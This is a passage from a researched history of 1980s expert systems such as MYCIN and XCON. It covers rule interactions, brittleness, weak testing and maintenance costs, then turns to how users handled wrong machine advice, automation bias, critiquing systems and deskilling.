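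In a plant, wrong information could also come from failed sensors, so Westinghouse's program checked its sensors before diagnosing a generator. Correct information could go out of date. *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes a Xerox program for diagnosing faults in a computer's disk unit. The developers worked on a prototype for three months, then had to stop for three more. By the time they resumed, a new disk had replaced the old one. The new disk had a single circuit board that a technician could simply swap, so the rules about the old disk were obsolete.

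### Unreliable rules

A rule can be wrong on its own, as when a specialist overestimates how strongly a symptom points to a disease. Rules that are each reasonable can also cause trouble together. Suppose a program like MYCIN has a rule that treats a weak immune system as evidence of strength 0.8 for Pseudomonas. If the evidence that a patient has a weak immune system is only 0.15, the rule does not apply, because MYCIN treated any condition that scored 0.2 or less as false.

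A specialist then adds a rule that a recent course of steroids is slight evidence, at 0.1, of a weak immune system. If the patient has taken steroids, the engine combines the two pieces of evidence:

0.15 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.235

This is above the threshold, so the Pseudomonas rule now applies and gives 0.235 × 0.8, or about 0.19. The new rule has changed the program's answer for an old case, and its author may never have read the Pseudomonas rule.

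MYCIN's 500 or so rules formed about 125,000 pairs. In most pairs the two rules were unrelated, but someone had to find the pairs in which they weren't. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the Stanford group's book on MYCIN, warned that it was nearly impossible to keep the expertise in a large, handcrafted program consistent if the program grew by small increments. Storing the expertise as separate rules was meant to make this easier. It made individual rules easier to read and change, but the rules still interacted.

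Consistency-checking programs could find some of these faults. They looked for rules that contradicted or duplicated each other, and for combinations of conditions that no rule covered. Suppose a chemotherapy program has two rules:

> If the white blood cell count is low, give 75% of the usual dose.
>
> If the platelet count is low, give 50% of the usual dose.

A checker can list the four possible combinations of low and normal for the two counts. If both counts are low, the rules give two different doses, and if both are normal, no rule gives a dose. The checker can report both problems without any medical knowledge.

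For the same reason, a checker cannot tell whether 75% is a safe dose. If a specialist sets the wrong limit for a low count, the rules may be consistent and still harm patients. Certainty factors also make checking harder, because a program like MYCIN is meant to contain rules for and against the same conclusion. A checker cannot easily distinguish a mistake from two findings that really point in opposite directions.

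### Terms that the user understands differently

One of MYCIN's questions was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. A yes could count as evidence for E. coli and Klebsiella, so misunderstanding a term in the question could lead to the wrong drug.

A patient might enter hospital with a broken leg and develop signs of meningitis the next morning. Asked whether the infection is hospital-acquired, one doctor answers yes because the illness began in hospital, while another answers no because the patient was probably infected before arriving. Both answers are correct as each doctor understands the question, but they will lead the program to consider different organisms and may change which drugs it recommends.

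Developers could look for such failures by having several doctors enter the same case separately and comparing their answers. The trials of MYCIN and of the four commercial diagnostic programs could not reveal them, because the researchers entered the data themselves.

### Cholera and the limits of the rules

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence, gave the best-known example of an input that an expert system's designers had not planned for. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he wrote that if a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended.

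Cholera kills by causing severe diarrhoea, which can drain the body of water and salts within hours, so the urgent treatment is to replace them. MYCIN's top rule was for choosing drugs, and tetracycline satisfied it, but MYCIN had no rule about replacing fluids.

McCarthy pointed out that the program's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. The program could therefore work out which drug would act against an organism, but not whether the patient would live long enough to benefit.

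A designer could have added a rule to replace fluids in patients with cholera. This would have handled McCarthy's example but not other diseases for which antibiotics are not enough, such as diphtheria, which also requires an antitoxin. Making MYCIN reject any case other than a blood infection or meningitis would have been safer. But that check would have caught only cases clearly outside MYCIN's subject, and a patient with meningitis may have a second problem that the rules do not cover.

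McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually could not detect when a case was beyond their limits. The word also came to describe a program's sudden loss of competence on cases its rules did not cover. A doctor can at least notice that a case is unfamiliar and call a colleague, but MYCIN presented its recommendation for cholera, which was outside its scope, just as it presented one for meningitis.

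MYCIN failed more safely when it did not recognise a name. Scientists identified the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease too late for MYCIN's designers to include it. A doctor who entered its name would have received the reply "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but at least showed that the program could not deal with the organism.

Bobrow and colleagues traced the problem to how most expert systems stored knowledge. They called MYCIN a shallow system because it had no model of how diseases and treatments work, a weakness that Schwartz and colleagues also pointed out. Such systems handled a single task and often did not indicate the limits of their knowledge. Bobrow and colleagues sensibly advised knowledge engineers to work out with the specialist when the rules would stop applying, but specialists can only describe limits they have thought of.

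Programs also dealt badly with exceptions. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy used the example of a database that states which things can fly. "Birds can fly" is a useful rule, but penguins and ostriches are exceptions, and someone may discover others later. People easily drop a conclusion when they learn a new fact, but in ordinary logic a new fact can never cancel a proved conclusion. McCarthy was developing a method called circumscription, which assumes that as few things as possible are exceptions. A programmer could then add a new exception without rewriting the old rules. This was still research, and McCarthy thought that common sense had proved very difficult to express formally.

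McCarthy did not conclude that MYCIN was useless. When he asked experts whether the program should be sold to doctors with small computers, some said yes, provided that someone kept its knowledge up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near ready, because it could not detect its own limits. McCarthy suspected that the second group was influenced by programmers' habit of treating users as idiots. He expected a doctor to know that cholera patients need treatment for diarrhoea. MYCIN was therefore safe only if the doctor already had the knowledge it lacked, and doctors were less likely to have that knowledge the more they needed help.

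### Values that the affected people do not share

Even a program with correct facts and sound rules may be designed for a goal that the people affected would reject. Suppose a hospital program recommends drugs for an infection that is unpleasant but not dangerous. Drug A cures 96% of patients but permanently damages the hearing of one in 100. Drug B cures 90% without affecting hearing, and the rest can take a second course of treatment. A program that ranks drugs by cure rate will recommend A even to a violinist, who might well prefer B to avoid the risk of hearing damage.

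If the specialists who test the program also care most about the cure rate, they may all approve its recommendation. Testing more cases in the same way will not reveal the problem. The developers would have to ask patients what they wanted, or have the program present the choice instead of making it.

R1 had a milder problem of this kind. A main reason for building it was to complete the orders that lacked necessary parts, about 20% of the total. But in July 1980 a manager at an assembly plant complained that this made the program less helpful. When the plant received an incomplete order, it built what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover components as spares. Staff could not build from R1's diagrams because they included parts that the customer had not ordered.

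The complaint shocked McDermott because R1 was doing what he had designed it to do. His team changed the program so that it configured each incomplete order twice, once with the missing parts and once without the components that depended on them. The change took less than a month of one person's work. The problem had lasted because the developers did not know how the plant handled incomplete orders, and the formal test had not revealed it.

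### What a successful test could prove

Digital had tested R1 carefully before using it. In October and November 1979, six experts checked its work on the 50 most recent orders, spending eight hours on the first, two on the second and about one on each of the others. R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of them concerned details that human configurers did not normally work out. The experts were extremely impressed, and people at Digital expected that R1 would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

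The problem reports of 1980 were therefore disappointing, but the test had given a fairly good indication of what to expect. Wrong component descriptions, incorrect rules and missing rules caused about three-fifths of the reports, so they affected roughly 24% of orders. The 12 mistakes found in the test's 50 orders also amount to 24%, if no order contained more than one. The comparison is rough, because orders became more complex in 1980 and McDermott's team rewrote the program. But it suggests that correcting the 12 mistakes had done little to prevent different mistakes on new orders. McDermott concluded that R1 had been given only a tiny fraction of the possible orders by the end of the test.

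Jon Doyle, another computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, thought that a few dozen successful cases were no reason to trust an expert system. In *Expert Systems Without Computers* (1984), he argued that a system might solve one case perfectly and fail on a slightly different one, or even on a simpler version of the same problem. It might also give no useful answer when some of the information was missing. People can often predict what a human specialist will do by imagining themselves in the specialist's place, but they could not predict an expert system's behaviour this way because its reasoning was too unlike their own.

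Statistics support Doyle's caution. If a program handles 36 randomly chosen cases without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 8%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a mistake. Doyle accepted that success on thousands of cases might justify trusting a program in all but the most unlikely events. But those events mattered most in some of the proposed uses, such as controlling power stations and detecting missiles.

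The test cases also had to be independent of the people who supplied the rules, and often they were not. Bobrow and colleagues advised developers to choose specialists who could pick suitable test cases. Knowledge engineers would write the rules by watching the specialists solve these cases, and could then test the program on the same cases. This was a sensible way to build a program, but the test was weak because a complication the specialist had never seen was likely to be missing from both the rules and the cases, so the program would pass anyway.

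The oil-services company Schlumberger had a related problem with its Dipmeter Advisor, a program that interpreted measurements of the tilt of underground rocks. The developers based the first rules on one expert's knowledge and learned only late in the project that several other experts worked in a very different style. A test marked by the first expert might have shown excellent results, while the others might have disagreed with many of the answers. The judges in MYCIN's meningitis trial similarly disagreed about whether to give penicillin alone.

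Some developers tried to find gaps in the knowledge they had recorded before they wrote any code. For Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the paper-handling parts of copiers, the team described the experts' methods in a document of more than 20 pages, plus over 100 pages of appendices. Experts corrected it, and then the knowledge engineers tried to solve new design problems by following it exactly. This exposed knowledge that the experts had been using without mentioning. Doyle thought such exercises were valuable but could miss gaps, because human readers tend to fill them with common sense without noticing, whereas a computer applies only what is written.

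Developers could also keep a library of solved cases and run the program on it after every change. If a new rule altered an old answer, they could find out why. The library had to include cases that the program had previously got right, since a correction might spoil one of them. During Digital's test, the team reran the orders that R1 had got wrong. This could show that a correction worked, but not whether R1 still got the other orders right. Even a complete library could reveal errors only in the cases it contained.

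Conventional programmers could check a program against a written specification. Bobrow and colleagues explained that with an expert system, the main difficulty was getting the specification right. McDermott's specialists swore that they had told him everything relevant to two parts of the configuration task, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. They had left things out, and his team later had to replace the procedures with rules.

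### The upkeep of XCON

XCON's rule set grew partly because each new batch of orders revealed something the specialists had not mentioned, and partly because Digital kept changing its products and giving the program more to do.

| Date | Rules | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | The prototype could configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | About 750 | Experts had corrected its work on harder orders |
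| June 1980 | About 500 | The team had rewritten the program and removed duplication |
| December 1980 | About 850 | The program had new tasks and corrections |
| 1986 account | About 3,500 | It also covered the more complicated PDP-11 computers |
| 1987 account | 6,200 | About half the rules were changing every year |

The last two figures come from different accounts, so they may not show a single year's growth. Much of the early work lay in unusual cases. The prototype's 250 rules were enough for simple orders, but the team needed about 500 more to deal with special situations.

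Bobrow and colleagues analysed about 2,500 of the rules that developers added after the first working version. Just under 40% made major improvements to the program's existing knowledge, and another 10% made minor improvements to its output. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% covered new tasks, such as planning where to put the equipment in a room. So roughly half of these rules improved work that the program was already supposed to do.

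Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. If half of its 6,200 rules changed each year, staff had to alter about 12 every working day, and any alteration could affect an answer the system already gave. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the whole system in it to make maintenance easier. Wright (1993) described maintenance as the most serious drawback to emerge after Digital began using XCON.

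Digital could afford this. By 1986 XCON was configuring more than 97% of VAX orders, and Bobrow and colleagues had heard that it repaid its development cost every few months. Its mistakes were also relatively easy to discover. In the early years a technical editor reviewed its diagrams before technicians used them, and a computer with a missing cable would not work once assembled. A patient's recovery or death would seldom have shown so clearly whether a rule in a medical system was wrong.

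### Accidents and missing reports

The working party of 1989 wrote that it was "pleasantly surprised" to find few dangerous or undesirable applications of expert systems. This was a judgement about how people were using the systems, not a count of injuries. In *Book reviews* (Ravetz, Neale and colleagues, 1990), Richard Thomas of the University of Leeds thought the conclusion justified by the limited knowledge available. But he warned that the dangers might appear only with time, as they had with asbestos and high-rise flats. He also thought the book said too little about how hard it was to build reliable systems.

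The best-known injuries caused by software in the 1980s came from the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Its software was a conventional control program with programming errors, not an expert system applying rules taken from specialists. The accidents are good evidence that software can kill people, but they cannot be used to estimate how often expert systems gave dangerous advice.

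A lack of famous accidents is also weak evidence that expert systems were safe, because few of them had much chance to cause harm. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) described its program as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever entered operation. That may have been too strong, since XCON, PUFF and GenAID were all in regular use, but many others never got beyond a prototype. If one recommendation in 10,000 caused a serious injury, a clinic that received 2,000 recommendations a year would expect one injury every five years. At that rate, ONCOCIN, which had limited use at a single clinic, could easily have caused no serious injuries.

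Most systems in use were also advisory, which made their errors harder to trace. If a doctor had followed a program's bad advice and the patient had died, the medical record might have shown only a severe infection and the doctor's prescription. If the doctor had noticed the mistake and ignored the advice, there would have been no injury and perhaps no record of the error.

Digital learned how often R1 went wrong because its staff reported problems on a form and an engineer investigated each report. About a fifth of the reports turned out to be false alarms. A hospital or power station without a similar procedure could have used a program with many faults and had few records of them.

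## What did people do when the machine's advice was wrong?

XCON's mistakes often showed up in the assembly plant, but with most advisory systems the person receiving the advice had to recognise a wrong answer before acting on it. David Woods, a researcher at Westinghouse, the company behind GenAID, studied how people solve problems with machines. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), he argued that the usual design of expert systems made wrong answers unnecessarily hard to recognise.

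He described an imaginary expert system that ran a consultation much as MYCIN did, and left readers to judge how many real systems worked the same way. In this system, the user gathers data at the start and filters out bad answers at the end, but takes no part in the reasoning in between.

Woods thought designers had ended up asking "how to use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment". As an example, he cited a 1983 report in which Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber suggested letting doctors enter the facts they considered important even if the program did not use them. That might have made doctors more willing to accept the advice without improving it. Doctors might also have assumed that the program had used those facts.

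Filtering out wrong advice is hard because a wrong answer may look like a right one. Woods listed a few ways a user might tell them apart. The answer might look odd for that type of problem, or the user might remember that the program usually failed in such situations. The user could also solve the problem independently and compare the results, but then the program would save no work. Woods wrote that researchers knew very little about how well people did any of this, or how much expertise it took.

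The problem also arises with simpler machines. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) gives the example of a pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood during surgery. It can be unreliable when blood flow is poor. If it shows 80%, the anaesthetist may have little time to work out whether the patient is short of oxygen or the reading is false.

### The double bind

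The user of an expert system was usually responsible for the result, as when a doctor prescribed the wrong drug on a program's advice. But the program controlled the questions and the reasoning, so the user could only accept or reject its answer. Woods called this a responsibility-authority double bind. He expected it to lead some users to always reject the advice, perhaps after finding grounds to call the program unreliable. Others would always defer to it, because the consequences of overriding a correct answer could be too serious for them.

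When people consult a human specialist, they usually hand over responsibility along with the decision, as a doctor does when referring a patient to a surgeon. People who used an expert system remained fully responsible for the decision, even though the system could make much of it for them.

Woods and colleagues later set out three ways in which a user could be in the wrong after the event:

- The user rejects the program's answer, and it was correct.
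- The user accepts the answer, and it was mistaken.
- The user rightly distrusts the answer but fails to find a better one.

People tend to judge a decision more harshly when they know the case ended badly. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, describes a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney in which anaesthetists tended to call care substandard when the outcome was bad and to accept the same care when the outcome was neutral. A user of an expert system who expects to be judged this way has a reason to choose the decision that is easier to defend. The study did not involve expert systems, so it does not show whether following a program's advice would have counted as a defence.

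Woods also cited evidence of the double bind from studies of conventional decision aids and of an automated steel mill. Written procedures could create the same bind. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the managers of one American nuclear plant required staff to follow every procedure word for word. Some procedures were incomplete or contradictory, yet staff were still responsible for the quality of the work. According to Hirschhorn's 1993 study of the plant, staff coped by using unofficial methods, which one worker described as doing what the boss wanted instead of what he said.

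### When rejecting advice makes results worse

Woods warned that a person and an expert system together could do worse than the system alone. A calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen even if the person catches many of the system's mistakes.

Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a user who rejects its advice finds the right answer 70% of the time. The user rejects half of the ten wrong answers and 10% of the 90 right ones. That leaves 81 right answers that the user accepts and 14 cases that the user works out alone:

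81 + 14 × 0.7 = 90.8

The pair does slightly better than the program. Now suppose the user still rejects half of the wrong answers but is a little more suspicious of the right ones, and rejects 15% of them:

76.5 + 18.5 × 0.7 = 89.45

The pair now does worse than the program, although the user catches as many of the program's mistakes as before. On average, the pair gains 0.7 of a correct answer each time the user rejects a wrong answer and loses 0.3 each time the user rejects a right one. Rejecting answers therefore helps only if more than 30% of the rejected answers are wrong. That share is 36% in the first example (5 of 14) and 27% in the second (5 of 18.5).

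A user who always defers scores 90 and one who always rejects scores 70, so deferring is much the better of Woods's two extremes here. A user who rejected every wrong answer and no right ones would score 97. To get from 90 towards 97, a user mainly needs to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, because a user who simply becomes more sceptical will reject more of both.

The figure of 70% is probably too high for the cases the program gets wrong. If those cases are unusual, the user may find them hard too. Suppose the user is right in only 40% of them, but still in 70% of the others. The first user would then score 81 + 9 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.4 = 89.3, below the program's 90. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, whereas a doctor might reasonably accept a lower score to avoid one fatal error.

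### Technicians and a scripted expert system

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians with different amounts of experience as they used an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. The program specified what to check, the technicians entered what they found, and the program used their entries to work towards a diagnosis.

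The cases often did not follow this script. Some involved conditions that the program's designers had not planned for. For example, a program might ask whether a motor runs at normal speed, but the motor runs normally for a minute and then slows down. The technician has to decide whether that counts as a yes, and the answer determines which faults the program considers next. Some instructions also left out details that technicians needed, and technicians who made mistakes had to notice them and recover.

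Technicians who only gathered the data that the program requested tended to follow it further in the wrong direction. Those who also thought about what the device should be doing and why the program needed each fact did better, because they were more likely to notice when its questions had stopped making sense. These more active technicians may also have known more about the device, so their approach may not have caused the better results.

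Research on written instructions supports the idea that understanding helped. Woods and colleagues described an experiment by Smith and Goodman (1984) in which people assembling an electrical circuit made more mistakes when their instructions only listed the steps than when the instructions also explained how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function. Someone who knows what a step is for can often fill in a missing detail.

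But active users can also make mistakes. In studies of real and simulated accidents at nuclear power stations, some operators kept following a written procedure after circumstances had made it unsuitable. Others saw that the procedure no longer suited the situation but adapted it badly, for example by overlooking a side effect. A program that encourages users to question its advice may therefore reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second.

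Will (1991), in *True and False Dependence on Technology*, tested how people responded to a faulty expert system. Participants used it to interpret pressure measurements from an oil well, and it led both novices and experienced analysts towards a wrong conclusion. Knowledge of the subject was evidently not enough to ensure that users noticed the error, though a test of one faulty system cannot show how often experts would miss other kinds of error.

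### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared different ways of giving the same advice. They asked 30 airline pilots to change the route of a simulated flight to avoid bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program:

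- In the sketching version, pilots drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out details such as the fuel and arrival time.
- In the request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- In the automatic version, they had all the same tools, but the computer also displayed a suggested route at the start.

The program calculated routes instead of applying rules taken from specialists, so it was not an expert system in the sense that MYCIN was. But it had a similar weakness, because it treated weather forecasts as certain. A pilot would know that a storm might move or grow in ways the forecast did not predict.

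Ten pilots used each version, and all of them worked through the same four cases in the same order.

| Pilots who chose this route | Sketching (of 10) | Request (of 10) | Automatic (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the computer's route north of the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: the slower route south of the storm | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: the risky eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: the shorter route north of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

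In the second case, the computer's help was useful. The southern route looked attractive because the storm seemed smaller there, but it had headwinds, used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots who sketched their own routes never looked at the wind map. Almost all the pilots who could get a route from the computer avoided this mistake.

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, tested how pilots responded to bad advice. In the automatic version, the computer first suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms, which could have grown and merged. A western route was better, and pilots could draw it themselves or get the computer to suggest it by allowing light turbulence and rain. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, compared with one of the ten who had to sketch their own routes.

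This is a large difference, but with only ten people in each group, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if the version had no effect. Layton and colleagues gave no significance test for it. The result is more convincing alongside the first case, where the differences between the groups were too large to be likely by chance.

All the routes that pilots chose in the first case were reasonable, but six of the ten who sketched their own stayed further from the storm than the route the computer suggested. They had to build the route one leg at a time, so at one point they zoomed in on the map to choose the next leg. The close view showed how near one option came to the forecast storm, and they started to think about what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and saw no problem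 with it.

Layton and colleagues had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not realised that the first case would show this effect. They admitted that, as designers, they had made the same mistake as the pilots and thought too little about the uncertainty in the weather.

### Was it over-reliance?

The four pilots who chose the eastern route over-relied on the computer, in the sense that they accepted wrong advice when they could have found the error. Layton and colleagues considered this label too shallow because it does not explain how the pilots reached their decision.

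The pilots with the automatic version did not simply accept the computer's suggestions. In the third case, nine of the ten worked out routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five of the ten pilots who sketched. Several found the western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end of the flight. They saw no other alternative, so they returned to the computer's suggestion without examining its dangers as closely. One of them later said he would have preferred the western route.

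Pilots could also make this mistake without a computer. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route built it himself, leg by leg. He always chose the next leg that kept him furthest from the nearest storm, and he never compared the whole route with a western one. Another pilot in the sketching group flew so far east around the weather that he used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Making people do more of the work themselves therefore did not guarantee good decisions.

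The timing of the advice may matter more than how much the user trusts the machine. Layton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, drew on both groups and concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's thinking could affect how they understood the situation as well as which solution they chose. If so, telling users to be more careful at the end would come too late, because the suggestion would already have influenced how they saw the problem.

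Layton and colleagues suggested having the computer display the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They recognised that this might also fail, since a pilot could concentrate on the two suggestions and miss a better third route. Another idea was to warn pilots when a route passed close to a developing storm, but that would protect them only from errors the designers had anticipated.

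### Criticism instead of an answer

Woods drew on studies of how people advise each other. In one, Alty and Coombs (1980) observed university computer users getting help from human advisers. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for specific information, thought about it and announced a solution. This usually solved a problem, but often not the one the user had. In the better meetings, the user and the adviser worked out together what the problem was. Woods noticed that the bad advisers behaved much like expert systems.

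One alternative was a critiquing system, which comments on the user's own solution instead of proposing one first. In Perry Miller's ATTENDING, described in 1983, an anaesthetist entered a plan and received comments on its risks and possible alternatives. Langlotz and Shortliffe's critiquing version of ONCOCIN commented where its own chemotherapy plan differed from the doctor's.

With a critiquing system, the user has to think about the case before seeing the program's advice, so a bad suggestion cannot shape that first assessment. This also makes some errors less harmful. If the program fails to recognise an unusual problem, it may offer no criticism, but the user still has a plan, whereas the user of a consultation system may have only its wrong answer. A critiquing system could still lead a user to abandon a correct plan, and it saves less time because the user has to make the plan first.

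Stephanie Guerlain and her colleagues tested critiquing in hospital blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist must check whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells, each of which carries known markers called antigens. If a sample does not react, the technologist can usually rule out antibodies to its antigens. But a weak antibody may not react, so a program that applies the usual rule can wrongly exclude an antibody the patient has.

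In *Critiquing vs. Partial Automation* (1994), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues gave one group of users a program that could rule out antibodies for them. A second group ruled out antibodies themselves, while the same program flagged apparent mistakes. On a case that the program's rules handled badly, users with the automatic version made more errors. The program had already ruled out the correct antibody, and many of them did not check its work. The critiquing group had examined the reactions themselves, so they were better placed to notice that something did not fit.

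In a later study, *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999), Guerlain and colleagues compared technologists who received critiques with others who used the same computer display without them. In three of the four test cases, no one who received critiques gave a wrong final answer. The fourth case was outside the program's competence, and some technologists in the critiquing group got it wrong, but the group did no worse than the one without critiques. The critiquing system also included a checklist of steps, which may account for some of the improvement.

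Critiquing suited blood banks because technologists already recorded their intermediate steps, so the program could warn them as soon as they ruled out an antibody too early. A control room operator might have no written plan to critique and no time to produce one. Critiquing also depends on users who can make a reasonable first attempt, so it offers less to beginners, who might find a finished answer more useful.

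### What the experiments could not settle

These studies give good reason to think that a program's design affects whether people notice its mistakes, but they are a poor guide to how often people would miss mistakes at work. The pilots trained for about an hour and a half and then worked through four cases, one of which the researchers had chosen because the computer's suggestion was bad. An operator who used the same system for years might learn where it failed, or might stop checking if it was right thousands of times in a row. A three-hour experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger, or whether users would keep the skills needed to check the system's advice.

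The pilots also had nothing at stake. In a real aircraft, a captain who saw thunderstorms on both sides of the planned route would have other information, such as weather radar and advice from air traffic control, and a strong reason to use it. Fear of blame might make the captain either more or less likely to follow the computer's suggestion.

It is also unclear who most needs protection from bad advice. Novices may lack the knowledge to recognise an error, but Will's study showed that experts can accept one too. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. But all the pilots were professionals, so the study could not compare experts with beginners.

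A recent trial suggests that training users to evaluate a machine's answers does not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to judge AI output critically. They could consult conventional sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a program based on a 2024 language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

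The doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, while the others scored 84.9%. If the whole difference arose in the three altered cases, the gap in those cases was about 23 percentage points. But the trial had no group without recommendations, and some of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the other doctors. The trial therefore did not measure how much worse doctors did with flawed advice than they would have done with none.

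The technology was also very different from an expert system. A language model produces text from patterns learned from an enormous amount of writing, and has no list of specialists' rules for a doctor to inspect. MYCIN could display the rule behind a question, and it rejected bacterium names it did not recognise. A language model can produce a fluent answer with a plausible explanation on almost any medical subject, so a doctor is less able to tell from the wording when the answer is wrong.

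## Did expert systems weaken the skills of the people who used them?

Users who have to catch a machine's mistakes must know enough to recognise them. Critics in the 1980s feared that relying on the machine would erode this knowledge. They used the word "deskilling" for the loss of a skill, or of the chance to acquire it, when a machine takes over part of a job. The word covered three predictions, any of which could be true without the others.

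Skilled people might lose practice when they rely on an expert system. A surgeon who has diagnosed appendicitis for years, for example, might do less of the reasoning and get worse at it. To show this, a researcher would have to test the same people without the program, once before they began using it and again months or years later. Testing them with the program would not be enough, because its help could hide the loss.

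Trainees who use an expert system from their first day may never have to think through a hard case themselves, and so may never learn how. Testing them before and after would not reveal this, because they would not have lost a skill. A researcher would have to train one group with the program and another without it, then compare how well they work unaided.

After installing an expert system, managers might replace skilled staff with less skilled, cheaper ones. The workplace could then lose expertise even if no individual lost any skill. Evidence of this would come from records of whom employers hired, how long they trained them and how well the work went afterwards.

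### Bainbridge on practice and knowledge

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how people could get out of practice and why newcomers might never get any. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls did the routine work and a human operator took over when something went wrong.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, and the process swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching the automatic controls may overshoot like a beginner when taking over. The operator then has trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own adjustments. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual,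 even though their skills may have faded.

Expert systems took over reasoning more than manual work, so Bainbridge's points about knowledge are more relevant to them. People recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they remember little of what they are taught in a classroom if they never apply it. She reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, a plant could run well for years and develop problems only after its older staff retired.

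Bainbridge also wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who works out what to do, and gets no practice in thinking. This is a problem for advisory systems. Although a person still made the decision, as developers often pointed out, that person could approve every recommendation and get little practice in making decisions.

She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so operators would also need to practise general problem-solving strategies. The most successful automated plants might need to spend the most on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

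Bainbridge argued from earlier research on operators, memory and attention, and did not compare operators' skills before and after automation. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched to manual control. That suggests the operators valued their skill, but it doesn't show that they were losing it.

Her argument also applies only to people who already had the skill. Before GenAID arrived, the power station operators who used it usually could not diagnose a generator, so they had little skill to lose. The engineers at the Orlando centre, who revised GenAID's rules and discussed cases with operators every day, probably got more practice than before.

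### Cooley and Zuboff on skilled work

Mike Cooley, an Irish engineer and trade unionist at the British company Lucas Aerospace, was more concerned with who controlled the work. In *Architect or Bee?* (1980) he argued that computers were doing to designers what factory machinery had done to craftsmen. Managers divided a job into parts, moved as much of the knowledge as they could into the machine, and left people with the rest. Cooley thought this was avoidable, and he wanted engineers to design computers as tools to support a skilled person's judgement.

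Cooley wrote mostly about computer-aided design, but his argument fits expert systems well, because knowledge engineers recorded a specialist's knowledge so that other people could use it. Some supporters of expert systems, such as Waldes and colleagues, openly recommended them for this reason. Such recommendations show what sellers offered employers, but not what employers did.

Wages are an unreliable measure of whether a job has lost skill. Bainbridge noted that workers whose jobs had been reduced to monitoring sometimes insisted on high pay as the last sign of a status that the work no longer justified.

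Shoshana Zuboff, of Harvard Business School, spent years observing and interviewing people whose workplaces were introducing computers. *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes pulp and paper mills where operators had judged the material by touch, smell and sound. After automation, they sat in control rooms and worked from figures on screens. Their old skills lost much of their use, but the new work required what Zuboff called intellective skill, the ability to interpret data and reason about a process they could not see. Whether operators acquired it depended partly on whether managers gave them training and access to the data.

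Zuboff studied computerised work in general, not expert systems. The screens in the mills gave operators more data to interpret, whereas an expert system did some of the interpreting for them. Her evidence that operators could gain a new skill therefore applies better to systems that displayed the measurements behind a diagnosis than to those that gave only the result.

### The part of expertise that rules leave out

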